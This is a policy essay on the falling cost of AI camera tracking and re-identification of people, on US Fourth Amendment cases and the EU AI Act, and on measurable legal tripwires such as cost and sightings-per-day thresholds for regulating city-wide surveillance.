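Getting access to the video can be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that going from public cameras to a list of everyone at a demonstration is clearly possible given a sufficient budget. Tracking people on 50 cameras for five hours costs about $7 in computing, plus the cost of matching faces. But if the cameras belong to 50 owners and an officer needs an hour to get the video from each, that work costs about $1,800 in wages.

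Stanley made the same point in 2019, writing that scattered ownership of cameras kept people's movements "practically obscure". Flock's shared network removes much of that obscurity for cars. ChinaFile found in 2020 that even in China, where police can order cooperation, coordination between the many camera systems was partial at best.

The law can stop a city from tracking people across its cameras even when it has the money and the software. The European Union's AI Act generally forbids police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, according to the International Bar Association's *The evolution of surveillance technology*. Hungary has passed laws that allow face recognition for petty offences, such as attending a banned Pride march, and civil society groups there say this breaks the Act.

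If matching people by clothing is legal, as Nguyen and colleagues' reading suggests, a police force in Europe could still follow people live without using their faces. It would lose track of them more often, so a ban on face matching would leave the police waiting for better re-ID.

The United States has fewer such limits. Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock promised to read number plates but built something that can track dissenters, and that the law hasn't caught up. Patel points out that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier or other third party, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. If courts treat video held by camera companies the same way, federal agencies could buy much of the access they lack, and the estimated date would again depend on price.

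Ball is right about searching video and keeping rough files on people, which governments already do. But following a named person across a whole city by their clothes and keeping correct tracks of everyone still depend on technical progress.

### Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow

Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and reported that most had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd himself had predicted that the best models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics,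 by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Other scorecards show a smaller error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, which predicted very fast progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that estimate to roughly 75%.

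These results are about AI's abilities, and they affect the dates here mainly through staffing and accuracy. If general models learn to run a control room or recognise people in changed clothes sooner than expected, several entries in the table would move from "never" to "this decade". The prices of processors, poles and fibre have no similar record of falling faster than forecast, and memory prices have done the opposite. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on jobs and economic output by now, so new abilities have spread slowly through ordinary institutions. Better test results won't speed up a city council that takes three years to approve a camera contract.

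For the poorer city, these considerations favour the earlier half of the range. The best single estimate for planners of when it could pay to follow 100 people live is 2028 to 2031. The 2053 date in the last column is a reminder that prices can stall for a long time.

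## Tripwires for law and policy

A poorer city could afford to follow 100 people live as early as 2028, and legislatures often take years to pass a surveillance law. A tripwire lets lawmakers agree in advance on a measurable condition and the response that takes effect when it occurs.

A usable tripwire needs a measurable quantity, a threshold, a named body to do the measuring, and a response that lawmakers have fixed in advance. "Act when tracking becomes too invasive" has none of these. For example, the national standards institute could publish the yearly cost of tracking people live on one camera, and once that cost fell below $100, police would need a judge's permission to link a person's sightings across cameras. The body that measures should gain nothing from the result. The response should take effect without another vote, because opponents can delay a vote for years.

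### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed what seems to be the earliest cost-based tripwire. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito argued that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, since following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents. He gave no cost figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated them.

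An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year with benefits and worked 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. Following a car secretly through a city takes five cars, one for each direction the target might go and one to move ahead. With one agent in each car and running costs of $5 an hour per car, the total is $275 an hour. A GPS device takes four agent-hours to fit and remove and has a $40 monthly fee, so it costs $240 whether police use it for one day or 28. The phone company Sprint charged police $30 a month to report a phone's location.

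| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Covert pursuit, five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes that a tracking technique violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy" if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the one it replaces. American courts use that phrase to decide whether police have carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires a warrant. The judge in each case would compare the costs.

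The rule fits the Supreme Court's early tracking cases. In 1983 the Court allowed police to follow a car on public roads with a beeper, which is about 2.5 times cheaper than covert pursuit. In *Jones* it ruled against police use of a GPS device, which over 28 days is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. But Bankston and Soltani chose their threshold knowing both outcomes, and any threshold between about 3 and 290 would have matched them.

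Camera tracking passes the test easily. Suppose it costs $300 per camera-year, slightly more than the $250 of computing in the earlier estimate, and a city has 10,000 cameras and a million residents. The cost per person per hour is

$300 × 10,000 / (1,000,000 × 8,760) = $0.0003

That is about 800,000 times cheaper than covert pursuit by car. The comparison isn't exact, because Bankston and Soltani left out equipment costs, while processor rental prices include them. People are also on camera for only part of the day. If the average resident appears 50 times a day for ten seconds each time, an hour of actual observation costs about six cents, still more than 4,000 times cheaper than pursuit by car.

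Whether the rule requires a warrant depends on how many people the city follows. Following 100 people live costs $7.6 million a year, or about $9 per person-hour, which is 29 times cheaper than using five agents on foot. Following five people with the same cameras would cost about $4.8 million a year, because most of the cost is fixed. That is $110 per person-hour, less than three times cheaper than the agents, so the rule would no longer require a warrant. Bankston and Soltani would avoid this by leaving out fixed costs, but then the result depends on which costs a court counts as fixed.

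The savings also depend on how long the surveillance lasts. *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani's summary of the article, describes GPS as 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect. That figure is for one day, and over 28 days it rises to about 770. Police could also adopt three techniques in turn, each nine times cheaper than the last, and cut the cost 729-fold without any single step crossing the line. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology but don't define a generation.

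The Supreme Court warned in 1983 against treating police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that their rule covers only radical increases in police power, but it would also cover routine work such as searching recorded footage. Watching three hours of footage from 50 cameras by eye takes 150 hours and costs about $5,300 in wages. With software, the same search costs about $75, mostly for two hours of an officer's time.

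They call the tenfold line "somewhat arbitrary" and offer it as one tool among several. No court appears to have adopted it.

### What American courts did instead

The Supreme Court has accepted that falling surveillance costs can threaten privacy, but it has not set a numerical cost threshold. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a suspect's phone location records, which averaged 101 points a day. The Court repeated Justice Alito's remark that long pursuits used to be costly and rare, and ruled that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It held that accessing seven days of such records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

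In 2021, a federal appeals court found that Baltimore police had violated reasonable expectations of privacy by filming most of the city from planes during daylight, according to The Record. Each person appeared only as a dot. The case is the closest precedent for re-ID because the planes recorded people's routes without their names or faces.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, refusing to set any threshold for how much phone location data police can obtain before it counts as a search. Police had obtained two hours of data from Google, which logged phones every two minutes to within about 20 metres. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could take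 the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then ask again from 12:30.

Street cameras may fall outside that ruling. Kagan noted that the 1983 beeper case concerned public roads, whereas a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Lower courts disagree about what this means for number plate readers such as Flock's.

| Case | Data at issue | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 2 to 3 plate photographs of a car a day, kept for 21 days | no |
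| *Riley*, California, September 2026 | four photographs from each of two cities | no |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | more than 50 sightings in a month, in several states | yes |
| Alabama, November 2026 | a search of the plate database | no |

*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives the most detail. Experts found that the city's 176 cameras had photographed the two plaintiffs' cars 475 and 325 times over four and a half months. The cameras stand in 75 clusters and cover a very small share of the city's roads. The judge agreed that a denser network could become unconstitutional at some point, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today".

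In *Riley*, police investigating two kidnappings got eight photographs, too few to reconstruct the suspect's routes. When Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, described the case in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), it was the first ruling on plate readers after *Chatrie* that he knew of.

The Oklahoma judge, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion in a case that involved far more data than *Riley*. A deputy had looked up a month of a car's movements because it had a California plate, then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence. Law professor Andrew Ferguson says in Smalley (2026), *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, that the ruling was the first to require a warrant for some plate searches.

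Most courts still side with the police. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose's network the next day. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November an Alabama judge found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive because a plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car on a public road.

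The number of sightings can't explain these results. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, a lower rate than in Norfolk, where the judge found no search. Hill gave more weight to what the database could supply on demand. The Norfolk case is now on appeal in the same circuit that ruled against Baltimore's planes.

If judges keep counting how often a system records a person's location, networks that follow people are more vulnerable to legal challenge than plate readers. Ten thousand cameras with 50 million sightings a day would record each of a million residents about 50 times a day on average, roughly twenty times the rate in Norfolk and half the rate in *Carpenter*.

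Ferguson (2025), in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, argues that police already need to treat it as a search when they use software that picks out every person, bag and hat in a city's video and follows them from camera to camera. In his view, the old rule that people have no privacy in public came from officers watching with their own eyes, so it doesn't settle the question for software that actively searches stored data. He also argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* require courts to treat city-wide analysis as a search, because it allows the long-term tracking that worried the justices.

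A trained network doesn't consult its training pictures, so Ferguson is wrong to describe a computer recognising a bicycle by searching a store of labelled pictures. His argument works much better for re-ID, which compares each new sighting with a gallery of stored ones. *Chatrie*, decided a year after his article, also supports his argument, because the Court worried about officials who pick a few hours from an "all-encompassing database".

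Ferguson would prefer legislation. He found no American law that regulates video analytics in general, only laws on particular kinds such as face recognition and plate readers. Virginia's plate-reader law, in force since July 2025, cut the time Norfolk keeps plate data from 30 days to 21 and limits sharing to agencies within the state.

### Limits on particular uses

The European Union regulates the use of a technology instead of waiting for a price or an error rate. Under Article 5 of its AI Act, police may not use "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, with three exceptions:

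- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act already requires national authorities to report to the European Commission every year, so they can count the uses.

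The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Searches of older recordings fall under the lighter rules for high-risk systems, which an amendment in July 2026 postponed to 2 December 2027.

Whether the ban covers tracking by clothing depends on the Act's definitions. The Act defines biometric identification as recognising physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish who someone is, by comparing those features with a database. Its recitals mention body shape, gait and posture, but clothing isn't a feature of the body. Ordinary re-ID software uses clothing and body shape together, so a court could reasonably find that it processes biometric data. A supplier could respond by cropping the images to clothing. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, using upper-body clothing alone kept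 about three-quarters of the score.

The other question is whether linking sightings establishes identity. Nguyen and colleagues think re-ID falls outside the category because a gallery of unnamed people is probably not the reference database that lawmakers had in mind. If they are right, police could get approval for one face match at a station and then follow the person by their coat for the rest of the day without further approval. No court appears to have ruled on this.

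American bans are easier to avoid. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, which many cities copied, covers technology that identifies people by their faces. The Illinois biometric privacy law, which applies to companies, lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, and excludes descriptions such as height and hair colour. Neither covers tools like Veritone's Track, which match bodies and clothes. A law that regulated "linking sightings of the same person across cameras by any means" would close the gap and cover future methods.

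### A company's red line

AI companies can also set limits on how customers use their models. In early 2026 the US Department of War wanted contracts letting it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

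In late February the department said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month.

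Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance is a poor tripwire for tracking. The term has no agreed threshold, and it isn't clear whether following 100 people, or storing a million unchecked routes, would cross it. A company also can't easily see what a customer does on a classified network. Most importantly, tracking doesn't need Anthropic's models, because anyone can download small specialised neural networks that detect and match people.

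A refusal can still matter for the next step, in which a general model reads the stored routes and answers questions about them. But it may delay that step only briefly, since Patel expects open models to be capable of this work by 2028. The dispute showed how a government may react when one supplier sets the limit, which is a reason to put limits in law.

### Candidate indicators

The table lists eight proposed tripwires. Their thresholds come from the estimates and tests in earlier sections, and the last column shows the status of each in December 2026.

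| Condition | Who measures | Response | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | | | |
| Computing for live tracking costs under $100 per camera-year | standards institute | a judge must approve any linking of sightings across cameras | no, about $250 |
| Computing to search 50 cameras for one person costs less than an officer's hourly wage | standards institute | police log every search with a case number | yes, about $4 |
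| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Software scores 0.90 on F1 with unfamiliar cameras and unchanged clothes | IARPA or NIST | independent test before any live use | unknown, no public scores |
| Best face software misses under 10% of listed people in an airport concourse | NIST | police publish false alerts for every live use | yes, 5% |
| **Procurement** | | | |
| A police tender asks for movement files on residents in general | privacy regulator | elected body votes before signing | yes, in Beihai |
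| Police match people continuously on more than 1,000 street cameras | privacy regulator | approval expires each year unless renewed | planned in Beihai |
| **Pooled access** | | | |
| One search reaches more than 1,000 cameras that belong to others | network supplier, with outside audit | warrant | yes, 83,000 |
| The average resident enters a searchable record more than 10 times a day | auditors, with volunteers | warrant to search back more than a day | no for American cars, about 2 |

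The poorer city could afford to record everyone's movements once the price falls to roughly the $100 threshold, which happens in 2029 in the middle case. The institute would have to price the same task every year, with a fixed detector, frame rate and accuracy, because a supplier could otherwise halve the price by tracking at five frames a second instead of ten. The response should stay in force once it starts, because prices can also rise, as memory prices did in 2026.

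The threshold of ten sightings a day lies between Norfolk's two or three and *Carpenter*'s 101. Auditors could count daily sightings as the Norfolk experts did, using volunteers' records with their permission. Courts and councils can easily understand the result, and it reflects new cameras, better software and wider sharing.

Pooled searches passed the 1,000-camera limit long ago. A Texas deputy's search for one woman covered 83,000 plate readers, including some in states where abortion is legal. Sanders reports that, according to the sheriff, the woman's family feared she would bleed to death after ending a pregnancy herself. A warrant rule with an emergency exception would have allowed the search if it was a real rescue, and would have left a record of the reason.

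Four of the eight conditions have already been met, including those on the price of a stored-video search and access to other people's cameras. Lawmakers who wait for live tracking to become cheap would needlessly delay their responses to these four, which could start now. The other four would still give warning of continuous tracking.

### The case against tripwires

Tripwires can take useful tools away from the police. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders of plate readers cite studies suggesting that the readers reduce car theft. Norfolk's police have used plate readers to find missing people and stolen cars. Experts told Smalley that the technology would be much less valuable to police if long searches needed a warrant. How much the police lose depends on the response. Logging a search takes an officer a minute, but a ban would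 prevent police from using plate readers to look for a missing child.

The Norfolk judge added that states and cities should be free to experiment with new policing methods, with public input. A threshold set years ahead could end an experiment that residents like. Each response could avoid this by letting an elected body keep the system after a public vote, as two of the procurement responses do.

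Evasion is a harder problem. A police force can stay under a limit of 1,000 cameras by running 999, or by splitting a larger network between two agencies. A limit that counts only police-owned cameras misses the others that police can search. In Norfolk, police could search 43 Flock cameras that belonged to others, a fifth of the total. Suppliers can hide the price of tracking by including it in a general subscription, and accuracy is unknown when nobody publishes the scores. Officers can satisfy a rule that requires them to give reasons by entering almost anything. In the Oklahoma case, the deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation".

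Audits by people outside the police would help with most of this, but they cost money, and the police usually hold the records. Tripwires do not constrain cartels or unaccountable governments.

The most serious objection is that a threshold can make everything beneath it look acceptable. The Norfolk ruling already has a little of this effect, since other cities can cite its "not today" to defend networks of a similar size, though no one knows how many more cameras would change the answer. A limit of ten sightings a day would make nine look acceptable. The Georgia police chief who stalked his former girlfriend used a network that photographs the average car about twice a day, which is below that limit.

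The Supreme Court avoided this problem for phones by refusing to set a threshold. In *Chatrie*, Kagan repeated an older example in which an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. Lawmakers could do the same for cameras by requiring a logged reason and an outside audit from the first search, and using thresholds only to add stricter rules.
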